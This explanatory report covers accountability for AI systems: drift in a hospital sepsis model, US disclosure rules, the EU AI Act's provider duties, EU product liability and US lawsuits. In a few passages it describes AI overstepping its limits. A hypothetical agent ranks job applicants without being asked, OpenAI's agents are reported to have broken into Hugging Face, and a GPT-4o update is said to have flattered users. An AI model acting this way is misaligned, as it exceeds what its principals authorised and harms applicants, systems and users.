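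The alarms can also change what clinicians do. A nurse who sees one may order a blood culture and antibiotics to be safe. Those orders are part of the criteria for suspected infection that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, so the alarm can help create the evidence that it was correct. Early treatment can have the opposite effect, because a correct alarm looks false if antibiotics prevent the organ damage. If a vendor retrains the model on such records, the model may learn the effects of its own alarms instead of the signs of sepsis.

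The four-system study could not rule this out because clinicians saw the alarms throughout. It did find that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels when the hospitals, which were already using alarms from the first version, switched to the second. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores, which a hospital can do only before it starts to depend on them.

### Who can see the change

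These changes show up in different ways, and a hospital needs to know which one has occurred, because retraining a model won't fix a field that a software update has mislabelled.

| What changed | What the data would show | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | More or fewer people above the threshold, and a different mix of ages, diagnoses or reasons for admission | The hospital, in its admission records and alarm log |
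| Recording | A jump in one measurement or diagnosis on a single date, while total deaths and admissions stay steady | The hospital, whose IT and billing staff know when they changed a system. Epic knows when its own update changed a field |
| Clinicians' behaviour | More cultures and antibiotics soon after alarms, or more alarms that staff dismiss | The hospital, in its records of orders and alarms. It also needs figures from before the alarms began |

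The hospital holds nearly all of this, while Epic knows the most about the model. Neither can easily tell whether a change is local. Four health systems had to combine their figures to show that the rise in alarms during COVID-19 was widespread. Only Epic has a relationship with every hospital that uses the model, so it could collect alarm counts from all of them without needing any patient's name.

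Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals set up a committee to monitor their models and give staff an easy way to report problems. Michigan had such a committee, with the authority to switch off the alarms, and without it the nurses' complaints might not have led to any action.

### What US rules require

From January 2025 until late 2026, federal rules required makers of certified record software to tell users 31 things about any predictive tool the software offered, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included who had built and paid for the tool, what data it had been trained on, how the maker had tested it and what its known risks were. The makers also had to apply risk management to their tools. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing records.

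On 26 October 2026 the responsible agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), finalised a rule called HTI-5 that removes both duties. The rule takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, with some parts following on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. ONC also wanted to reduce costs for software makers.

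The agency has a point, since a nurse dealing with many alarms is unlikely to read 31 facts about each tool. But the disclosures were probably more useful to the people deciding whether to switch a tool on. A buyer who had read that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes would have known what to test. The disclosure requirement had existed for only about a year when ONC proposed to drop it, which is little time to demonstrate a benefit. Vendors can still publish the information, and a large customer can demand it in a contract.

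Hospitals have a separate duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. This requirement took effect in May 2025. HTI-5 changes the rules for certifying software but not the hospitals' duty.

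The second version of Epic's model uses age, so a hospital that runs it has reason to check whether its accuracy differs by age. The results so far are fairly reassuring. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no major differences in accuracy by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with different rates of sepsis. A hospital that uses another vendor's tool must still find out what inputs it uses, but the vendor's duty to disclose them is ending.

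### Can a small hospital check the model?

Wong, Currey and colleagues advise every hospital that uses the model to test it locally. Ideally, the hospital would run it with the scores hidden, decide what counts as sepsis, compare the scores with what happened to each patient, and then choose a threshold. It would repeat the test regularly and after any major change. An editorial published with the 2021 study argued that health systems must employ data scientists for this work, which a university hospital can do more easily than a rural one with a single IT manager.

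A small hospital that hired a data scientist would still have too few sepsis cases to measure the alarm's performance precisely. Mass General Brigham's study included two critical access hospitals, a US category of small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months, an average of 51 each. If the alarm caught 60% of 51 cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 47% to 73%. To narrow that to five points either way, one of these hospitals would need about 370 cases, which would take more than three years. By then its patients, its software or the model would probably have changed. If a minority made up a tenth of the patients, the hospital would have only about five cases for checking whether the alarm works equally well for them.

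Local training is just as difficult. Mass General Brigham trained the second version on about 250,000 visits from five months of 2023. One of its small hospitals would need around 20 years to collect that many. It might need fewer, but all four systems in the other study also trained the model locally before using it, so that study doesn't show how the model would perform at a small hospital without local training.

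A small hospital can do simpler monitoring by counting alarms, which requires no definition of sepsis and no data scientist. In a hospital with 20 patients, a rise like the one during COVID-19 would increase alarms from about 13 to 29 a week, which someone would notice on a spreadsheet. The hospital can also ask nurses whether the alarms make sense and give a named person the power to turn them off. This monitoring would catch a sudden change in the number of alarms, but not a gradual loss of accuracy if the number stayed the same.

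It is therefore unreasonable to expect each small hospital to prove alone that the model is accurate. Epic or a network of similar hospitals could pool cases and publish the results by type of hospital. The model was tested at the two small hospitals in Massachusetts because they belonged to a large system with its own researchers. An independent hospital of the same size has the same duty to its patients, but it depends on the vendor for evidence, which the vendor will soon no longer have to provide.

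## The EU AI Act: when a customer takes over the provider's duties

A hospital that sets its own alarm threshold for a vendor's model, or trains the model on its own patients' data, partly decides how the product behaves. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a customer that changes a product enough becomes its provider and must meet the duties the vendor previously had.

Most of those duties concern high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety check, such as medical devices. The others are intended for uses that the Act lists in eight areas, including education, policing and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

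### Who has to do what

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, test accuracy and security, carry out a conformity assessment, register the system, monitor it in use and report serious incidents |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, enter suitable data, keep logs for at least six months, and tell the provider about problems. An employer must also tell its workers and job applicants that it uses the system |
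| Supplier of a component | Agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will give the provider |
| Maker of a general-purpose model | Document the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks |

One company can have several of these roles. The model makers' duties already apply, although makers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission.

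### Three ways to become the provider

The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, gives three ways for another organisation to become the provider of a high-risk system. One is to put its own name or trademark on a system that is already on the market. If the hospital offered the triage assistant to nearby clinics under its own name, it would become the provider even without changing the code. A contract between the hospital and the original vendor could divide the duties differently.

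A customer also takes over the provider's duties by making a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. Schnurr points to the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a company doing a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on anything the change did not affect.

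The last way a customer becomes the provider is by giving a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that is. Suppose a firm feeds a general chat system a job description and a batch of CVs, and uses a carefully written prompt to get a ranked shortlist. The firm is now the provider of a hiring system, even though it has not changed the model.

A separate rule makes a manufacturer the provider of an AI safety component that it sells in its product under its own name. A company can also become the provider of a general-purpose model by retraining it heavily enough to cross the one-third threshold, as Cursor seems to have done.

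### A retailer's hiring tool

Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs against a set profile of skills. The vendor, which has assessed the tool for that purpose, is the provider, and the retailer is the deployer. The retailer and the vendor then make a series of changes.

The retailer first uses the tool for every job it advertises, from cashier to accountant. The purpose is still recruitment, but the vendor never checked whether the tool can judge accountants. The Act does not specify how much a customer can broaden a tool's purpose within one listed use. The answer probably depends on the vendor's instructions, because the Act defines a system's purpose by what the provider wrote in its instructions, sales material and documentation. The duties would probably move to the retailer if the instructions limit the tool to entry-level jobs,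 and stay with the vendor if they cover applicants in general.

Next, the retailer's HR department retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications. If the vendor planned for this and assessed it in advance, the duties stay with the vendor, under the exemption for planned changes. Otherwise, who holds the duties depends on how retraining affects the tool. Retraining could make it more accurate overall but less accurate for applicants over 50, and a large enough drop would affect compliance. The retailer would therefore have to do some of a provider's testing to find out whether it had become one.

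The department also uses the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights. Suppose the tool gives applicants one score out of 100 for a skills test and another for unbroken employment. A woman who took two years off to raise a child gets 90 and 40, and a rival gets 70 and 80. She leads by 75 to 73 if the test counts for 70% of the total, but loses by 65 to 75 if the two scores count equally. The tool now penalises career breaks more heavily, even though its code and training data are unchanged. The retailer can argue that the vendor foresaw such changes because it built the settings page, so the duties probably stay with the vendor. This is less clear for a setting the vendor offered but never tested.

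Then the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, which changes the tool's accuracy considerably. No duties move, because the vendor is already the provider, but it may need to assess the tool again if its first assessment didn't allow for a new model. The retailer must still watch for problems, even if it doesn't know that the model has changed.

Finally, the retailer uses the tool to decide which staff to promote. It feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used in training or testing, and adds a feature that analyses videos of the candidates. This is the clearest case. The retailer very likely becomes the provider, because promotion is a separate use on the Act's list and the new data and feature bring new risks. The main uncertainty is the video feature. If it infers people's emotions, it may fall under the Act's ban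 on emotion recognition in workplaces, in which case no assessment could make it lawful.

### A general assistant in the HR department

Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody has decided to build or buy a hiring tool. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general assistant for all its employees. The HR staff still rank applicants themselves, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. The company may have given the assistant a high-risk purpose without noticing.

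An exception in the Act could help the company. A system for a listed use does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's assessment. A short summary of a CV might qualify. But the exception never covers profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate people, for instance to predict how well they would do a job. A table comparing candidates comes close to profiling, and scoring each candidate almost certainly is profiling. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasons, and the authorities can disagree.

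Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. Several companies, including Microsoft, which sells a general assistant, supported or commented on the research, though the views are Schnurr's own. The concern is reasonable, since few employers could carry out a conformity assessment if someone's prompt made one necessary. But an applicant who loses a job because of a bad ranking is harmed just as much when the ranking comes from a general assistant.

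A sensible approach would distinguish help with reading from help with judging. Staff could ask for summaries, but an employer that lets them ask for rankings would have to accept the provider's duties. An employer that doesn't want those duties can forbid rankings in its staff policy, though it would need to check that staff comply.

### What the first provider still owes

When a customer takes over the provider's duties, the first provider stops being the provider of that system, but it remains responsible for the unmodified copies it sells to others. It must also cooperate closely with the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, specifies that this includes supplying enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, warning it about known limitations and failures, and giving it access for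 testing.

The retailer needs this help because it knows what it changed but not how the tool works inside. To use the tool for promotions, it needs to know how the vendor tested it and where it tends to go wrong. Yet the vendor may not find out that a customer has taken over the provider's duties. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require the customer to tell the vendor, and a company with thousands of customers can hardly monitor what each one does.

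A first provider can refuse to cooperate if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The hiring tool's vendor probably could not use this exception, because its tool was high-risk from the start. The exception is more useful to the maker of a general assistant, which can put the restriction in its terms of use. It is unclear whether one sentence in the terms is enough, or whether the maker must also try to block such uses.

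An employer that ignores a clear restriction could then have all of a provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to meet them. In practice it would have to stop using the assistant for hiring. That seems fair if the maker really discouraged this use. But if the maker advertised the assistant to recruiters while its terms forbade using it for hiring, the advertising would be evidence that hiring was an intended purpose. The maker might then be the provider of a high-risk system itself.

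### Agreements with suppliers

A provider and each supplier whose models, tools or services it builds into its system must specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give so that the provider can comply with the Act. The EU's AI Office may publish template contract terms, but companies would not have to use them.

Such an agreement often covers only one step of the chain. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a company selling a general-purpose system may lack full information about the underlying model if another company made it. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, uses a model from OpenAI. A vendor that built a hiring tool on Copilot would have a contract with Microsoft but perhaps none with OpenAI. Similarly, a company that rents a model through a cloud host may have no contract with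 the model's developer or with the supplier of the data used to fine-tune it.

Suppliers that publish tools, services or components under a free and open-source licence do not need an agreement. The free version of LiteLLM would qualify for this exemption, but the enterprise edition probably would not. Without the exemption, a volunteer could have to sign an agreement with every company that downloaded the code. The provider still has to make sure its system is safe, so it has to check the free components itself.

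The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, even those that anyone can download. A vendor that built its hiring tool on a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.5 would therefore seem to need a written agreement with Moonshot, which might not know that the vendor exists. Perhaps the licence and published documentation could together count as the agreement, but the Act does not settle this.

It is also unclear which duties remain for a supplier that has banned high-risk uses. The ban frees it from having to cooperate with a customer that turns its system into a high-risk one. But Schnurr notes that the rule on written agreements has no such exception, so the supplier might still have duties if someone uses its system as a component of a hiring tool.

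### What changed in July 2026

The high-risk rules, including Article 25, were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, mainly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one standard, on quality management, had come out since. So no authority has yet been able to enforce Article 25.

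Systems already on the market by those dates stay outside the rules until someone significantly changes their design. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a vendor could keep selling the 2027 version of its hiring tool for years without a conformity assessment. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The exemption may discourage vendors from improving older products. The retailer may also avoid the rules, since using an old tool on existing staff changes its purpose but not necessarily its design.

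The amendments introduced fines for breaching the duty to cooperate or the duty to make written agreements. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a supplier with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones that the law calls small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so one with a turnover of €100 million would pay at most €3 million. People harmed by a system do not receive the fines and have to seek compensation under other laws.

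Both sides must make the written agreement, so a small vendor might be fined because a much larger supplier refused to sign, unless the regulator took their unequal bargaining power into account.

*EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Parliament officials provisionally agreed in March 2026 to extend the duty to cooperate to makers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The final law includes the penalties and adds AI models by name to the supplies that need a written agreement. But the detailed duty to cooperate with a new provider still falls on whoever first supplied the AI *system*. A company that sells only a model has to give its customers the standard documentation and anything else it agrees to in the contract. This favours model makers with more bargaining power than their customers.

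The regulator can also change when the provider does. Under the amended Act, the AI Office generally supervises a system if the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and regulated products. If a retailer became the provider of such a company's hiring tool, supervision would seem to pass to the retailer's national authority, which might know much less about the model.

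Companies are still waiting for guidance on many of these questions. In June 2026, Schnurr reported that the Commission had published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk but was still preparing its guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification. Neither seems to have appeared by early December. The July amendments set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with other product laws, but added none for the guidelines on Article 25.

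### An agent that nobody told to hire

Article 25 assumes that a person or company changes a system's purpose, but when an AI agent plans its own steps, there may be no such person or company. Suppose a shop manager asks a general-purpose agent to make sure the shop has enough staff for Christmas. The agent finds three vacancies, opens the applications in the company's mailbox, ranks 200 applicants and invites ten to interviews. That is a high-risk use, though the manager didn't ask for a ranking and the agent's maker didn't offer a hiring tool. Schnurr considers the rule on new purposes "not well-suited" to such cases and asks for guidance.

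The maker and the employer could each have prevented this. The maker could have built the agent to ask permission before ranking people, which would have protected applicants to every company that used it. The employer chose to let the agent read the applications. The employer is also more likely to find out first, from the agent's logs or from a puzzled applicant, although the Act requires logs only for systems that are already high-risk.

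One workable rule would treat the employer as the new provider once it knows, or should know, what the agent is doing and lets it continue. The employer would then have chosen the purpose in any ordinary sense. But the rule would apply too late to protect the first 200 applicants, so the maker should also have to build in a reasonable safeguard. The maker should not be able to avoid that duty just by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms, because the agent, not the customer, would be breaking them.

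Written agreements don't work well here either. If the agent looks up applicants in a search engine, the search company is supplying a service to a hiring system. Schnurr points out that this connection is made only while the agent is running, so the search company may not know about it. The open-source exemption usually wouldn't help, because most free web services are not open-source.

### When the supplier claims a trade secret

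A supplier that does know what its customer needs may still refuse to share it. Article 25 protects trade secrets, but that protection covers only paragraphs 2 and 3. Paragraph 2 contains the duty to cooperate with a new provider. Paragraph 3, on product manufacturers, does not require anyone to share information, but paragraph 4, on agreements with suppliers, does. The reference to paragraph 3, which the July amendments left in place, may therefore be a drafting mistake. The Act's preamble says that suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets, but a preamble only helps to interpret a law and creates no rights of its own.

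Many of these conflicts are easier to resolve than they look. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether the hiring tool underrates older employees, and the vendor replies that its weights and training data are secret. The vendor can withhold both and still provide error rates by age group, a list of known faults and an interface for the retailer to run its own tests. The July amendments encourage this by requiring "targeted" access and documentation sufficient to assess compliance.

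Information about how the vendor chose and labelled its training data is harder to protect. A provider must show that the data was suitable, and the retailer cannot do this by testing the tool from outside. These details can also be very valuable, and Mercor's customers feared losing them most in the breach. An independent expert could inspect the vendor's records and tell the retailer only whether they meet the Act's requirements. But the provider of a hiring tool normally does its own conformity assessment, so the two companies would have to choose and pay for the expert themselves. If the vendor refused even this, the retailer could not complete its assessment and would have to stop using the tool on its staff.

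## The EU Product Liability Directive: who pays for a defective system

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), better known as the Product Liability Directive, is one of the laws under which people harmed by an AI system can claim compensation. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies put on the EU market from 9 December 2026. Products put on the market before then stay under the 1985 law. Some summaries give a start date one day later because of an error in the published text, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected.

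### Liability without fault

The directive imposes strict liability, under which a company must pay if its product was defective and the defect caused the damage, however careful the company was. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company was careless. The usual argument for strict liability is that the company chose to sell the product and can spread the cost of accidents across its customers through prices and insurance, while the injured person would have to bear it alone.

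A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires, even if its manual lists every possible danger. A court has to consider the product's foreseeable uses, including some kinds of misuse, and whether the product can keep learning after it is sold. The court also has to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, so the maker of the ward alarm in Schnurr's imaginary hospital could not simply blame the updated risk score.

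Under strict liability, a product can make mistakes without being defective. The developers of the skin-cancer detector that Cooper and colleagues imagined could no longer defend themselves by showing that they had worked carefully, but they could still argue that nobody is entitled to expect a perfect detector. The directive gives courts only a general standard for deciding what people are entitled to expect. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm, courts must take its failure to do so into account.

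### Who counts as a manufacturer

The directive settles an old dispute, described by Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, about whether software is a product. Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's own device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A company that puts its own name on another company's product also counts as its manufacturer.

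The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the finished product's maker built the component in or agreed to its inclusion. Components include digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, such as the live traffic data in a navigation device. An internet connection does not count as a component because the manufacturer does not control it, but a device that becomes dangerous when the connection drops may itself be defective.

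If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A shop is normally liable only if the injured person cannot identify any responsible company in the EU and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so volunteers are exempt. An app that a company gives away as part of its business is still covered, as is, in most cases, software supplied in exchange for users' personal data. The free version of LiteLLM is harder to classify because the company behind it also sells an enterprise edition.

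### Control after the sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The new directive removes this defence for software, updates and connected services that are still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorises a change, or if it can send updates.

A manufacturer can be liable for a bad update, for failing to send an update that the product needed to stay safe, and for harm caused by what the product learns after the sale. If an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users caused a recognised mental illness in someone covered by the new rules, OpenAI could not avoid liability by arguing that the model was not defective at launch. The directive does not require anyone to supply updates, although the Cyber Resilience Act requires security updates for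 many products. A manufacturer is not liable for a missing update if it offered one and the owner didn't install it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights arguably loses control much sooner than a company that runs the model on its own computers.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, also becomes a manufacturer. Product safety law defines which modifications are substantial. Where it has no test, a modification is substantial under the directive if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. If a clinic retrained the triage assistant without the vendor's agreement, the clinic could become liable for the resulting errors, unless it proved that the fault lay in a part it had not changed. The vendor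 would remain liable if it had authorised the retraining.

A manufacturer's liability normally ends ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear, but a substantial modification also restarts that period because the modified product counts as new. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that modifying or updating an older product after the new rules start to apply may therefore bring it under them. If a model keeps learning, it may be hard to say which of hundreds of small changes had that effect.

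### A €300,000 injury

Suppose a company sells a bedside monitor for people with severe lung disease. The monitor tracks the patient's breathing at night and phones for help in an emergency. An AI firm sold the company the model that interprets the readings. The company also uses a free software library, maintained by two unpaid volunteers, to put the readings in order.

In 2028 the company sends every monitor an update with a new version of the library. A bug in this version drops some readings. The model should report the gap, but it has always filled in missing readings with normal ones. One night a woman stops breathing, her monitor stays silent, and she suffers brain damage. Her loss is €300,000, made up of €190,000 for care, €80,000 in lost income and €30,000 for pain and suffering. The directive covers pain and suffering only if national law does, which this example assumes.

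She can claim the full €300,000 from the monitor's maker, which is liable for the whole product, including the parts it bought or downloaded. The maker can't argue that the monitor worked when she bought it, because it sent the update itself. She can also claim the full €300,000 from the AI firm, because its defective model helped to make the monitor defective. Under this rule, called joint and several liability, each company is liable for the whole sum, but she can't collect more than €300,000 in total. She can therefore pursue whichever company is easier to sue or more likely to be able to pay.

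She has no claim under the directive against the volunteers, because they never put a product on the market. Their bug still made the monitor defective, and the monitor's maker is liable for that. This seems fair, since the company chose the library, could have tested the new version before sending it to patients, and earned money from the monitor. The volunteers may not know that the monitor exists. If the maker were not liable for defects caused by the library, a manufacturer could reduce its liability by building products from free parts.

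The two companies then divide the loss between themselves under national law. Suppose a court divides it like this:

| Cause | Share | Amount | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the free library | 40% | €120,000 | Monitor's maker |
| Update sent out without proper testing | 30% | €90,000 | Monitor's maker |
| Model's failure to report the gap | 30% | €90,000 | AI firm |

If the woman collected the full €300,000 from the monitor's maker, the maker could recover €90,000 from the AI firm. If she collected it all from the AI firm, that firm could recover €210,000 from the maker. Which company knew about the problem doesn't affect her claim, but it may affect how the companies divide the loss. If the AI firm had known that its model hid gaps and had not told its customer, a court might well assign it a larger share of the loss.

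If the monitor's maker had gone bankrupt, the AI firm would have to pay the whole €300,000 and would probably recover little of it. That is hard on a company responsible for 30% of the loss. But without joint and several liability, the woman would get only €90,000, and she had even less influence over the monitor's design than the AI firm did.

No contract can reduce what either company owes her. If the AI firm's terms capped its liability at a year's fees, as cloud contracts often do, the cap would not affect her claim, but it might limit what the monitor's maker could recover from the AI firm, depending on national law. The directive expressly allows a manufacturer to agree not to seek repayment from a software firm that has fewer than 50 employees and meets a financial limit. If the AI firm qualified and the monitor's maker had agreed to this, the maker could not recover the €90,000. *EU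 Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that the German and Slovak drafts left this provision out. The German government considered it unnecessary because existing contract law already allowed such agreements.

### Proving what went wrong

The woman still has to prove her damage, the defect and the link between them, and all she knows is that the monitor stayed silent. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the monitor's maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the device's logs and the test results for the update, and to present it in a form she can understand. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document.

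These powers help with the accountability horizon. She can sue the monitor's maker without knowing that the AI firm exists, and may then learn of the firm from the documents. The three-year limit for starting a case against the AI firm begins only when she knows, or should know, that the firm may be liable.

If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the monitor was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, breaking them, for example by failing to keep the required logs, could trigger this presumption. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

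The most important presumption for AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The woman would then have to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely. She would not have to explain how the model works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Much will depend on how much difficulty courts consider excessive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, which may conflict with the directive's general ban on stricter or looser national rules.

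### How a company can escape liability

Besides showing that a defect arose later and outside its control, a company can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or that a legal requirement caused the defect. A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from its customer's instructions. The AI firm could use this defence if the monitor's maker had told it to fill in gaps so that a loose sensor wouldn't set off the alarm.

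The most contested defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. This is judged by the most advanced knowledge anyone could have obtained, even if the company didn't have it, including while the product was still within the manufacturer's control. If researchers publish a surprising flaw in a type of model, a manufacturer that can still update its product may lose the defence from then on. Countries can restrict this defence, and Finland's draft omits it.

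A manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming a hacker who exploited a security flaw that made the product defective. The injured person's own carelessness can reduce the compensation, however, for example if she ignored an update that would have prevented the injury.

### Losses the directive leaves out

Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work and any data used for work are excluded. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears. Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026) gives the example of an app that wipes a photo library. The library's owner could claim the cost of restoring the photos, but would probably get nothing if a free backup existed.

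Many of the losses in earlier cases would fall outside these limits, even if they had happened in the EU after the start date:

| What happened | Why the directive would not cover it |
|---|---|
| Thieves copied Uber drivers' licences | A leak does not destroy or corrupt data. Data protection law may give a right to compensation |
| A hiring tool ranked an applicant lower because of her age | Discrimination alone does not count as damage. She would need to use equality law |
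| A host's mistake cost a lender business | The lender is a company, and its loss is purely financial |

The directive covers harm to people but not lost money, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents. JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive would not change that. The exclusion of lost money will matter more as agents take over more shopping and banking.

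### Which countries have passed the law

The directive takes effect through national law, which each member state has to pass by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had published drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, with no government bill before parliament. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person may have to rely on the old national rules for the time being.

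### Objections, and the law the Commission withdrew

The directive can be alarming for a small software maker. Januschewsky, who is about to test a first app with outside users, thinks it matters more than the AI Act to small firms that build software. A one-person business could face a claim far larger than its income, and EU countries are not allowed to cap the amount. *Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), argues that strict liability will discourage organisations from using AI agents if they have no practical way to manage and insure the risk. The paper promotes its own system for managing that risk, but the concern about insurance is reasonable. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 2030.

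Consumers have reason to worry that the directive protects them too little. An injured person still has to find a lawyer and enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and may get nothing if nobody could have discovered the defect. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination.

A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap. It covered claims based on a company's fault, and would have made it easier for claimants to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and to link the fault to the harm. It could also have helped victims of discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

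In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the July amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already provided a full rulebook. Her reply is weak on compensation, because the Act doesn't provide for any. The Product Liability Directive does, but only for certain losses.

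The critics also want rules for harm that occurs before a product is on sale. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed this problem with the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei. The issue became more urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face could not claim under the Product Liability Directive because it is a company. Even a person's claim might fail if the model that injured them was still in testing, because the developer could argue that it had not yet put a product on the market.

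## US courts: the Workday and Character.AI cases

The EU wrote new rules for companies that supply AI, but American judges have mostly had to apply older laws to them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants rejected by many employers sued the company that supplied the hiring software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her son's death, along with Google, which she said had supplied the app's underlying technology. Judges let most of both cases go ahead, but no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates or whether the app caused the son's death.

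### One supplier behind a hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. According to his complaint, he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's software, without getting any of them. He found vacancies on sites such as LinkedIn and followed links to Workday pages on the employers' websites. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he had applied.

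Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that rejected him. A single rejection proves very little about an employer, but Workday was involved in all of his rejections. He says its screening tools had a disparate impact, meaning they held back applicants who were Black, over forty or disabled more often than others, whether or not anyone intended this.

Federal law forbids employers and employment agencies to discriminate, and Workday replied that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin ruled on Mobley's arguments in July 2024, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024):

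| Mobley's argument | What he would have to show | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Workday acted as the employers' agent | Employers handed it a task of their own, such as rejecting applicants | Goes ahead |
| Workday is an employment agency | It regularly finds workers for employers | Dismissed, because Mobley found the jobs himself |
| Workday is an indirect employer | It interfered with his chance of a job at another company | Not decided, because the agent argument was enough |
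| Workday discriminated on purpose | It meant to disadvantage a group. Knowing about the effect is not enough | Dismissed, but Mobley may ask to bring it back if evidence turns up |
| Workday helped employers to break California law | An employer discriminated, and Workday knew and helped | Dismissed with a chance to rewrite it, because he had accused no particular employer |

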